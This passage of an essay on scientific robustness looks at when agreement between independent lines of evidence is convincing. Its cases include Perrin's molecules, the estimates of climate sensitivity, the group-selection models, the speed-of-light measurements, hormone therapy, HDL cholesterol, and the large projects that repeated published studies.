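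So Hudson seems to be right about how Perrin chose a value for N. But Perrin appealed explicitly to the variety of the phenomena on the separate question of whether molecules exist. Using a trusted method to check others also tests the trusted method. If the sky, the droplets and the radium had all given 10²⁰, Perrin would have had to ask whether grains of resin really behave like molecules. Something like this did happen on a smaller scale. Planck's value, from a theory that few physicists understood in 1909, was 6.1 × 10²³, much closer to the truth than the value from the emulsions. Although Perrin knew his own method better than anyone, the doubt about his grains arose only from a comparison with another method.

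### How much will the earth warm?

Perrin's methods agreed on something that now seems beyond doubt, so climate sensitivity is a better test of what agreement can do while a question is still open. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues tried to narrow that range by combining all the main evidence in one calculation.

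Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre of the earth's surface. As the planet warms, it sends more heat back to space, and the warming stops when the extra heat going out equals the extra heat trapped. If each degree of warming sends out λ more watts per square metre, the sensitivity is

S = 4/λ.

If λ is 1.3, S is about 3.1 °C. Halving λ to 0.65 raises S to 6.2 °C, but increasing λ by 0.65 lowers S only to 2.1 °C. A modest uncertainty about λ therefore leaves a long tail of high values for S, and this has made the upper limit of S especially hard to establish.

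The assessment used three lines of evidence:

- **Processes.** Satellite observations and detailed models show how clouds, water vapour and ice change as the air warms. Adding up their effects gives λ directly, as about 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44.
- **The historical record.** The earth has warmed by about 1 °C since the nineteenth century. To infer λ from this, one needs to know how much heat the oceans have absorbed and how far aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have offset the greenhouse gases. The result is about 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.55.
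- **Ancient climates.** About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the earth was 3 to 7 °C colder than before industrialisation. About 3 million years ago, in the Pliocene, it was 1 to 5 °C warmer. Ice cores and chemical traces give estimates of what caused the difference.

For each line of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues worked out how probable that evidence would be for each possible value of S. They multiplied these likelihoods together and then by a prior, which represents how plausible each value was beforehand. This applies the rule for updating odds to a whole range of hypotheses at once. They found a 66 per cent probability that S lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and a 90 per cent probability that it lies between 2.3 and 4.7 °C.

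The first two lines show how the combination works. If their errors are independent and bell-shaped, the best estimate of λ weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation:

λ = (1.30/0.44² + 1.07/0.55²) / (1/0.44² + 1/0.55²) ≈ 1.21.

The standard deviation falls to 0.34, which is smaller than either line has alone.

### Testing the assumption of independence

All three lines of evidence depend in some way on global climate models, so a fault in the models might bias all of them. Sherwood and colleagues went through the possible shared errors one at a time and asked which way each would shift the estimates of S. Some would shift the estimates from two lines in opposite directions. For example, if aerosols cool the earth less than scientists think, the estimate from the historical record is too high. But the ice age was very dusty, and the same mistake about dust would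 make the estimate from that period too low. Combining the lines partly cancels an error like this.

They found one error that would bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. In recent decades, the warm parts of the tropical oceans have warmed more, relative to the cool parts, than the models predicted. This pattern favours clouds that reflect sunlight, so it has held back warming. If the pattern is temporary, warming will speed up when it fades. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, then both the historical estimate and the process estimate of S are too high.

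To see how much this mattered, the team treated part of the error in each line as common to both, with a standard deviation of 0.21. That leaves separate errors of 0.39 for the process evidence and 0.51 for the historical record. Combining the lines reduces the separate errors to 0.31 but leaves the common part as it was, so the total is

√(0.31² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.37,

compared with 0.34 if the errors were independent. In terms of S, the 90 per cent range from these two lines widened from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The dependence made little difference because the common error was smaller than the separate ones.

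The team also allowed for connections that nobody had thought of, by leaving out whole lines of evidence and by changing the prior:

| Calculation | 66 per cent range for S (°C) | 90 per cent range for S (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without the process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the Pliocene | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
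| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without either ancient climate | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All the evidence, all values of S equally likely beforehand | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| The same prior, without the process evidence | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

The lower limit of the 90 per cent range never falls below 2.0 °C, but the upper limit varies from 4.6 to 6.9 °C. The lower limit therefore deserves more trust, although both come from the same calculation.

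The team explained the difference by listing what would have to be true for S to be extreme. For S to be 1.5 °C or less, clouds would have to counteract warming in a way that neither satellites nor detailed models indicate. Aerosols would also have to have cooled the earth very little, or the oceans would have to keep warming much more unevenly than expected. And the temperature changes of the ice age and the Pliocene would have to be smaller than the evidence indicates, or those climates would have to be a poor guide to ours. So a value this low would require all three of these separate mistakes. A value above 4.5 °C would also require several mistakes, but less surprising ones.

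The team also left out evidence from a sudden warming about 56 million years ago because it could not show that this evidence was sufficiently independent of the Pliocene evidence. It excluded from the main calculation a popular method of selecting the climate models that best match present-day observations, since that method might overlap with the process evidence.

### Criticism and later estimates

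The IPCC relied heavily on the assessment in 2021, when it raised the bottom of its likely range from 1.5 to 2.5 °C. In 2022 a critic redid the calculation with the same equations but a different statistical method. Changing the method alone made little difference and, if anything, raised the estimate. But when the critic also replaced some of the inputs with figures that seemed more recent or better justified, the central estimate fell to 2.16 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. This is a serious challenge to the lower limit, which had held when any one line of evidence was removed. Removing a line shows what happens if that line is worthless, but not if several inputs are each slightly wrong in the same direction.

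Marvel and Webb, two members of the original team, examined how much such choices matter in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025). They compared two published accounts of the ice age. One put the cooling at 5 °C, give or take 2, and the other at 6.1 °C, give or take 0.4, and they also differed about what caused it. With the same simple model, the first account gives a 90 per cent range for S of about 1.2 to 3.7 °C, and the second gives 2.6 to 4.7 °C. The evidence from the ice age therefore depends on which account is used, and an assessment that relies on only one will look more certain than it should.

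The most important recent change also comes from research on ancient climates. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper et al., 2026) allows for differences between past and present patterns of ocean temperature. As Carbon Brief's *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely* explains, ice sheets strongly cooled the northern oceans during the ice age, which produced more low cloud and so more cooling. Carbon dioxide will not have that effect today, so the ice age makes the modern climate look more sensitive than it is. Ice sheets, mountains and vegetation also amplified the warmth of the Pliocene. With these corrections, the paper puts S at 2.8 °C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. This narrows the range considerably at the upper end, but the corrections to both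 periods now depend on how atmospheric models respond to patterns of ocean temperature, so the estimates from the two periods could share an error.

Other new evidence is mixed. Skeie (2026) found that adding the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 hardly changed an estimate from the historical record, because ocean heat content had already been rising steadily. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, estimated a moderate value using the ice in clouds. However, IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* describes a study of the models that best match satellite measurements of incoming and outgoing radiation. Those models give a short-term response to doubled carbon dioxide of 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. The short-term response is in practice always smaller than S, but a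 higher value for one usually goes with a higher value for the other. Gyuleva, one of the researchers, said the result needed confirming with evidence from different sources.

### When the evidence disagrees

Jacob Stegenga has argued that philosophers who praise agreement choose unusually tidy examples. In a chapter of the volume by Soler and colleagues, he accepted that scientists use robustness everywhere, but asked what to do when different kinds of evidence conflict, as they often do. They may contradict each other outright, or be so different that it is hard to say whether they agree. In 1977, for example, an airliner stood for hours in Alaska with its ventilation off, and most of the people on board caught influenza, apparently from one passenger. This suggests that the disease spreads through the air. Laboratory tests show that the virus can survive on steel for a day or more, which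 suggests that people can catch it by touch. There is no obvious rule for weighing the laboratory results against the outbreak.

Stegenga published a more formal argument in 2013, modelled on Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. Suppose three lines of evidence each rank three hypotheses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three lines favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote produces no consistent ranking. Stegenga showed that every other way of combining rankings also violates at least one condition that looks reasonable.

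One reply is that evidence usually tells us more than an order. Suppose that these are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second line | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Third line | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

The rankings are the same as before, but B is now clearly ahead because it is never far behind, while A and C each do badly on one line of evidence. Scientists therefore have a rule for combining discordant evidence when they know the likelihoods and the errors are independent. Stegenga's difficulty returns when they have to obtain those likelihoods. They would have to estimate how probable the outbreak on the aircraft was if influenza spreads mainly by touch, and experts could reasonably give very different answers.

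Multiplying likelihoods can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one survey puts the depth of a lake at 10 metres and another at 16, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The usual formula for independent errors gives a combined estimate of 13 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.7. But if the depth were 13 metres, each survey would be wrong by three times its stated error, so it is more sensible to conclude that at least one of them has an error nobody has allowed for. A random-effects analysis uses the scatter between studies to estimate this missing error. Here it also gives 13 metres, but with a standard deviation of 3. Marvel and Webb recommend this kind of analysis for combining published studies of the climate. They also recommend giving more weight to the models that fit the evidence best, and asking experts to state their prior beliefs openly. These steps still require judgement,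 but they let others see where it was used and try alternatives.

When results differ, scientists can find out why. When the IPCC was writing its 2013 report, estimates of climate sensitivity from the historical record centred on about 2 °C, while process studies and models pointed to the upper part of the range from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. An article republished by Skeptical Science calls this divergence worrying and describes the effort to explain it. One cause was the uneven warming of the oceans, which the simple calculations behind the historical estimates had ignored. Sherwood and colleagues report that the historical record is compatible with higher sensitivities once calculations account for this unevenness.

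Researchers look harder for faults in a result that disagrees with the others, which can bias their corrections toward agreement. A correction accepted only because it brings a stray result into line adds no independent support. The correction for ocean patterns has better support because there is a physical reason for it and observations show that the uneven warming happened. But nobody yet knows whether the pattern will last, and the agreement between the historical and process evidence partly depends on whether it does.

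### What made the strong cases strong

Perrin's table would have been nearly as convincing with half as many rows. It mattered more that the methods could easily have disagreed by factors of thousands, and that any one value could have been wrong by a factor of two without weakening the case for molecules. The argument for a precise value of N required much smaller errors, and that value was wrong.

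The agreement was also more convincing because at least one method was reliable on its own. Perrin measured the radius of his grains in three ways and repeated the gamboge experiments with mastic, another resin. Agreement among a dozen methods as imprecise as the one based on the sky would have been weaker evidence, because imprecise methods agree more easily.

The climate assessment team identified specific ways each line of evidence could be wrong and worked out which other lines the same mistake would affect. Its case against a very low sensitivity is stronger than its case against a very high one because a very low value would require several unrelated mistakes, while the upper limit depends more on what happened in one ice age and on the choice of prior. The same evidence can therefore be robust for one conclusion and fragile for another, and the 2022 recalculation shows that even the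 stronger conclusion depends on inputs that experts still dispute.

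## What happens when the lines of evidence share an error?

The climate assessment team could allow for a shared error because they had found one. A shared error that nobody has found produces illusory robustness. Wimsatt closed his 1981 paper with an example in which capable biologists mistook a dozen models for independent support.

### Twelve models of group selection

Natural selection usually favours traits that help an individual leave more offspring. Group selection is the proposal that it can also favour traits that help a group, such as restraint in using food, because groups with those traits outlast or outbreed groups without them. Most leading theorists of the 1970s thought group selection rarely mattered, and mathematical models seemed to support them. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve models that differed in most of their simplifying assumptions. Almost all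 implied that group selection would be significant only under extreme conditions that are rare in nature.

Wade had also tested group selection in flour beetles. When he set selection between groups against selection within them, group selection prevailed over a wide range of conditions. This contradicted the models, so he examined their assumptions and found five that kept recurring. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. According to Wimsatt, all five assumptions were biologically wrong, and each by itself made group selection look weaker than it is.

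One assumption the models shared was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. Biologists had known since Darwin that differences in reproduction matter far more to selection than differences in lifespan, so the models left out the larger effect. Another was that individuals from all the groups mix and mate at random. New groups then start out much alike, so selection between groups has little effect.

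A model from 1964 shows how much one assumption can affect a result. In the model, mice settle in haystacks and breed there before their descendants spread out again. Haystacks founded only by altruistic mice produce more descendants than selfish ones, so the model includes group selection. But biologists, in *Nature* and afterwards, took it as a decisive argument against group selection. In *What Bret Weinstein gets wrong about group selection*, David Sloan Wilson, a biologist who defends group selection, objects to the model's assumption that selfish genes completely replace altruistic ones wherever the two meet. Under that assumption, altruism has mostly lost before the haystacks compete.

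Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice does not explain why they all made assumptions that counted against it. Wimsatt attributed these assumptions to a shared habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals, which made the assumptions seem harmless. A thirteenth model by someone with the same habit would probably have reached the same conclusion as the other twelve. Wade's beetle experiments could give a different result because the beetles' behaviour did not depend on how anyone thought about groups. The experiments removed most of the reason for trusting the models' agreement, but they do not show how often group selection matters in the wild, where no experimenter chooses the groups.

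### What correlated evidence is worth

Most lines of evidence share some but not all of their error. Suppose n methods estimate the same quantity, and each method's error averages zero and has variance σ² (the average of its square). Let c be the correlation between the errors of any two methods, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If c is not negative, we can treat each error as the sum of a part common to all the methods, with variance cσ², and a part specific to that method, with variance (1 − c)σ².

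Averaging the n results divides the variance of the separate part by n but leaves the common part as it was. The variance of the average is therefore

cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/n = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

For N independent methods, it would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent methods that the n correlated ones are worth:

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

As n grows, N approaches 1/c and never passes it.

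| Number of methods | Worth if c = 0.01 | Worth if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 4.98 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 5 |

In the climate assessment, a shared error gives the process evidence and the historical record a correlation of about 0.18. Two lines of evidence with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, but a hundred would provide about as much as five.

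The correlation c is hard to estimate from the results themselves. Shared error moves both results the same way, so the gap between them depends only on the errors the two methods don't share. A correlation of 0.2 brings results about 11 per cent closer together than independent errors would, and few scientists know their errors well enough to notice that. At 0.9 the results are 68 per cent closer, which anyone who assumed independence would take for excellent agreement.

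### A blind spot sets a floor

Some faults fool every method completely, but only in certain cases. Suppose that each test comes out positive for every true claim, and that 1 per cent of false claims have some feature that makes every test positive for them too. The other false claims each pass a test 30 per cent of the time, independently. The probability that a false claim passes n tests is then

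0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ.

The second term quickly shrinks toward zero, but the first doesn't change. Five positive results have a likelihood ratio of about 81, compared with 412 without the blind spot. Ten have a ratio just under 100, compared with about 169,000. More tests can't raise the ratio above 100, so they can never make a claim that starts at odds of 1 to 100 more likely than not.

A different kind of test can lower the floor. If one new method passes only a tenth of the false claims that all the others pass, the limit rises from 100 to 1,000, whereas any number of extra tests with the old blind spot would leave it at 100.

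### The speed of light

Physicists who measure a constant of nature seldom have a stake in the answer, and they often use methods with little physics in common. Between 1935 and 1941 they nevertheless agreed on a wrong speed of light. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives these figures, some of which later physicists had corrected:

| Year | Measurement | Speed (km/s) | Error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
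| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The 1935 experiment used a rotating mirror, while Anderson and Hüttel turned modulated light into an electrical signal. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, settled on 299,776 km/s for the speed of light, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, which differs from Birge's by about four times his stated error.

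In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results from six investigators, using four quite different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. His explanation was that a new apparatus usually gives odd results at first, so the experimenter looks for faults and corrects them one by one, stopping when the answer comes close to the accepted value. Even if the methods had unrelated faults, the same accepted value determined which faults went uncorrected, so using different instruments does not protect against this problem.

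Birge was probably part of the problem. Isaac points out that he had recommended 299,776 as early as 1934, based partly on preliminary data from the mirror experiment. He later calculated that experiment's error as 6 by separating its observations into good and bad ones. With all the observations kept, the error is about 13, and the modern value lies less than one and a half errors away.

Radar engineers helped to break the agreement. During the Second World War, the British system Oboe guided bombers by timing radio signals. Its engineers found that Birge's value for the speed of light produced systematic discrepancies, which mostly disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson met a similar problem while adapting an American system for surveying. An error in the speed of light caused errors in the measured distances, which surveyors could check on the ground.

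However, it is sometimes right to correct a stray result towards the others. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, describe how Birge reworked a 1907 electrical measurement of the speed of light in 1929, changing it from 299,710 ± 30 km/s to 299,790, close to Michelson's 1927 figure of 299,796. The last two figures are within 4 km/s of the modern value, so physicists had better figures in 1929 than the one Birge recommended in 1942. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a correction is justified or merely convenient.

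### Other constants

Measurements of other constants besides the speed of light have gone wrong in similar ways. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of their 1986 study, give the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron. It was wrong by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same value would have repeated the error. They also describe six measurements of how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has traced the cause to the experiments.

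Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Henrion and Fischhoff found stated errors too small for every constant they examined except one. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. This ratio should equal 1 if all the calibrations are right, and the results clustered so closely around 1 that, given the stated errors, unbiased measurements had only a 1 in 200 chance of doing the same. Experimenters seem to have biased their results towards 1 because they knew it was the right answer.

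The errors physicists stated were small partly because of how they estimated them. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that a laboratory often based its estimate on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series cannot reveal a constant bias.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, estimated the size of the problem from 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If stated errors were accurate and followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined error in fewer than one pair in a million. For seven fundamental constants, 7.8 per cent of pairs differed by that much. Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounts for some of that. In medical research the figure was 2 per cent, so medicine did no worse than physics by this standard. Bailey also found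 that physics measurements published close together in time agreed better, as one would expect if physicists shared expectations or methods. The medical data showed no such pattern.

Lines of evidence can come to share an error without anyone cheating. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own, where results published after 2002 clustered around one popular value. An astronomer must choose among published inputs, possible corrections and reasonable ways of discarding data, and can easily settle on the choices that give a familiar answer. Most of the 31 studies explicitly compared their result with earlier ones. However, *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) credits following the crowd with pointing physicists in productive directions in cosmology and in the theory of the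 strong nuclear force.

Hiding the answer during the analysis removes this particular error. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group measured the electric charge on niobium spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 times the charge of an electron. These were very close to the multiples of one third expected from free quarks, but other experimenters found no free quarks. The group then added a random number to its data and did not look at the number until it had finished the calculations. This time the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which no major theory predicted.

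### Hormones and heart disease

Studies can also share an error because they compare the same kinds of people. In the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of observational studies compared women who took hormones after the menopause with women who did not. In their combined results, the risk of coronary heart disease was about 35 to 50 per cent lower among the women who took hormones.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. When the investigators stopped this trial early, in 2002, they estimated that the hormones had raised the risk of coronary heart disease by 29 per cent, with a range of 2 to 63 per cent. A parallel trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect on that risk.

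Women who chose hormones were on average better off and healthier to begin with. Since nearly every observational study compared these women with women who did not take hormones, further studies mostly measured the same bias more precisely. If the errors of thirty studies had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the studies together would provide slightly less information than two independent ones. A Californian study had given a warning of this bias in 1987, when it found that women who took hormones also had lower death rates from accidents, suicide and homicide, which hormones can hardly prevent.

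Many of the observational studies also compared women who were currently taking hormones with women who never had, so they tended to miss anyone who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped or died. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the largest of these studies as if it were a trial, counting from when each woman began treatment, and much of the conflict with the trial disappeared. They attributed most of the rest to differences in how long the studies followed the women and how long after the menopause treatment began. Women in the trial were 63 on average, older than most women who start hormones, and researchers still dispute the effect on those who start earlier. So the observational studies were wrong about the women in the trial, but the two kinds of study also measured somewhat different effects.

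### Choosing methods with different biases

Epidemiologists have a method for avoiding such mistakes, called triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. They add that agreement is most persuasive when the biases would push the results in opposite directions.

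Triangulation differs from meta-analysis, which pools similar studies to get a more precise answer. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that researchers who triangulate look for studies that might well give different answers because their biases differ. Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in *Nature* in 2018 that replication is not enough, because repeating a flawed study can repeat its flaw.

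Likelihood ratios show why the direction of a bias matters. Suppose one kind of study is biased towards finding that a treatment works. It finds a benefit 90 per cent of the time if the treatment works and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Another kind is biased the other way. It finds a benefit 40 per cent of the time if the treatment works and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so a positive result has a ratio of 8. If the errors are otherwise independent, positive results from both kinds have a combined ratio of 12.

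To use this reasoning, a researcher has to predict each bias before seeing the results. Marie-Jo Brion, Debbie Lawlor and colleagues did something like this in 2011 for breastfeeding. In England, better-off mothers breastfed for longer, so their children might have done well because of their family background. In the Brazilian city of Pelotas, breastfeeding had little to do with income. Breastfed children were slimmer and had lower blood pressure in England but not in Pelotas, which suggests that family background explained the English result. Breastfed children had higher IQ scores in both places, so family background is a weaker explanation for that difference.

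### HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein, or HDL, carries what people often call "good cholesterol". For decades researchers believed that raising it would prevent heart attacks. Three kinds of evidence bear on this, and one can say in advance how each might mislead:

| Evidence | How it might mislead |
|---|---|
| Cohort studies, which follow people over time | People with high HDL tend to be slimmer and more active, so HDL could look protective even if it does nothing |
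| Genetic studies | A gene that raises HDL may affect the heart by some other route |
| Drug trials | A drug that raises HDL may have other effects, good or bad |

In 2009 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration combined 68 cohort studies with more than 300,000 people. After allowing for other known risks, it found that people whose HDL cholesterol was one standard deviation higher had about 22 per cent less coronary heart disease. The studies agreed fairly well, but they could all have shown this pattern because people with higher HDL were slimmer and more active.

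Genetic studies of this kind use Mendelian randomisation. Parents pass on one version of a gene or the other more or less by chance, so people who inherit a version that raises HDL should not differ much from others in diet or exercise. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL without much affecting other fats in the blood. If HDL were as protective as cohort studies suggested, carriers should have had 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. They had 1 per cent fewer, with a range from 12 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more. A score that combined 14 such variants also showed no clear benefit, though its wide range included a reduction of nearly a third. The same method did find a strong effect for low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the "bad" kind, so it could detect a cause.

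The drug trials are harder to interpret individually. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent, and patients who took it had 25 per cent more cardiovascular events. But it also raised blood pressure, which could explain the extra events even if raising HDL is protective. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third, with little effect on LDL, and made no difference to events among nearly 16,000 patients. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and lowered LDL by about a third. The fall in LDL should have reduced events even if HDL had no effect, but the drug did not reduce them, at least over the trial's roughly two years. Anacetrapib reduced coronary events by 9 per cent, about what one would expect from its effect on non-HDL cholesterol.

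The genetic studies and the trials share few weaknesses that could hide a real benefit, and they agree that raising HDL cholesterol does little to prevent heart attacks. The cohort studies disagree because of a source of error they could not detect. The genes and drugs in these studies mainly changed how much cholesterol HDL particles carry, so what the particles do may still matter more.

### Where triangulation can fail

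Triangulation depends on different methods having unrelated biases. *GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence (GATE)*, a 2025 plan for using triangulation in psychiatry, states this as an assumption. The assumption may be false even when the methods look very different. *Triangulation in biomedical research*, a commentary from the same year, warns that several methods can inherit the same flaw from their data. If hospitals often record heart attacks as something else, a cohort study and a genetic study that both use hospital records can err in the same direction.

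*Evidence triangulation in health research* (2025) recommends first identifying the most important weaknesses in existing studies, then looking for new evidence that doesn't share them. It sorts biases into three kinds, using alcohol and dementia as an example. Heavy drinkers may also smoke (confounding), many people understate how much they drink (measurement), and some heavy drinkers die before they are old enough to develop dementia (selection). A new study that measured drinking perfectly would still have the other two problems.

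Researchers can also choose their comparisons after seeing which ones agree. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* treats triangulation mainly as something to design in advance, by varying the method, population or measurement. This helps prevent selective choice, but it takes more money and coordination than collecting existing studies.

When results conflict, triangulation has no fixed rule for deciding between them. *Rethinking Evidence Generation for Vaccine Safety in Pregnancy* advises checking first whether the studies estimate the same thing in the same kind of people, which the hormone studies did not quite do. It also argues that a small randomised trial that finds no harm should not automatically override a well-designed observational study that finds one. Suppose a complication affects 1 in 1,000 pregnancies and a treatment doubles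 the risk. In a trial with 2,000 women in each group, we would expect two cases in the untreated group and four in the treated group, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Even when all the lines of evidence agree, it is hard to say how strong the case has become. *The role of estimation in Mendelian randomization*, also from 2025, accepts that the strength of triangulated evidence is subjective. It argues that researchers should use a genetic study to adjust their confidence that something is a cause, not to predict how much a particular treatment would help. A gene acts over a whole lifetime, while a drug may act for only a few years. This makes it difficult to assign each line of evidence a defensible likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios.

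Researchers also cannot plan around a bias that no one has thought of. Bailey describes how physicists at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, spent five years measuring the mass of the Z boson before they learned that passing trains affected their measurements. Current leaked from the electric railway, ran along the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnets. All four of LEP's detectors depended on the same beam, so comparing their results would not have exposed the fault. The physicists found it only after they improved their monitoring of the magnetic field and noticed variations they could not explain.

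## How often do scientific conclusions survive independent checks?

The cases of molecules, the speed of light and HDL cholesterol are well known because their outcomes, good or bad, were instructive, so they can't show how often an ordinary scientific conclusion survives a new check. Since the early 2010s, several large teams have tried to find out by retesting published claims in bulk.

The Institute for Replication's *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) distinguishes three ways a claim can hold up. A claim is reproducible if other people can get the published result from the original data and code, robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data support it, and replicable if new data support it. Most of the projects count a check as successful if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. A result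 is statistically significant if a result at least as far from zero would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real effect.

### Repeating studies with new data

The psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39 per cent of the time (The New York Times, 2026). That figure, published in 2015, is based on the teams' own judgement of whether their results matched the originals. Statistically significant results appeared in 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. The rate for repeats was about 50 per cent in cognitive psychology and 25 per cent in social psychology.

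Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 prominent papers. Of the 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers, 43 per cent were significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with about 87 per cent expected if the original experiments had been right. The median effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original experiments. Findings of no effect held up more often, in 11 of 15 cases, but that test is easier to pass because a small experiment can miss a real effect.

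The largest project so far is SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the part of SCORE that used new data to test 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. For 49 per cent of the papers, the new result was statistically significant in the original direction. For 40 per cent it was not significant, and for 10 per cent it was significant in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

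Chance can't easily explain all the reversals. If none of the effects existed, about 2.5 per cent of the 274 new tests, or 7, would have been significant in the wrong direction by chance, but 24 were. Some of the reversals probably occurred because the effect differs from one group of people to another or because one of the two studies was flawed.

Small samples don't explain most of the failures either. The typical repeat had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But a real effect may be smaller than the original study reported, so a failed repeat does not show that there is no effect. A repeat with 545 people, the median sample size, would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about one time in three.

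The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 standards and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. Four of these standards were also used in the cancer project:

| Standard | Cancer biology (97 effects) | SCORE (papers) |
|---|---|---|
| The original and the repeat, pooled, give a significant result | 62% | 75% |
| The repeat is significant in the original direction | 43% | 49% |
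| The repeat's estimate lies in the original's 95 per cent range | 43% | 39% |
| The original's estimate lies in the repeat's 95 per cent range | 18% | 29% |

Pooling makes it easier for a claim to pass because it counts the original result again. Suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a repeat with 545 people finds 0.03, which is too close to zero to be significant. Together they give a correlation of about 0.09, which is significant, so the claim passes even though the new evidence hardly supports it. The standard in the bottom row is hard to meet because a large repeat has a narrow range, and an exaggerated original estimate will fall outside it even if the effect is real.

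A successful repeat is strong evidence against a fluke. If repeats nearly always succeed when an effect is real and as large as reported, and succeed 2.5 per cent of the time when there is no effect, then a success is about 40 times as likely in the first case as in the second. But Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its repeat can share a faulty measure or a hidden common cause, and repeating the study does not guard against errors of that kind.

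### Giving many analysts the same data

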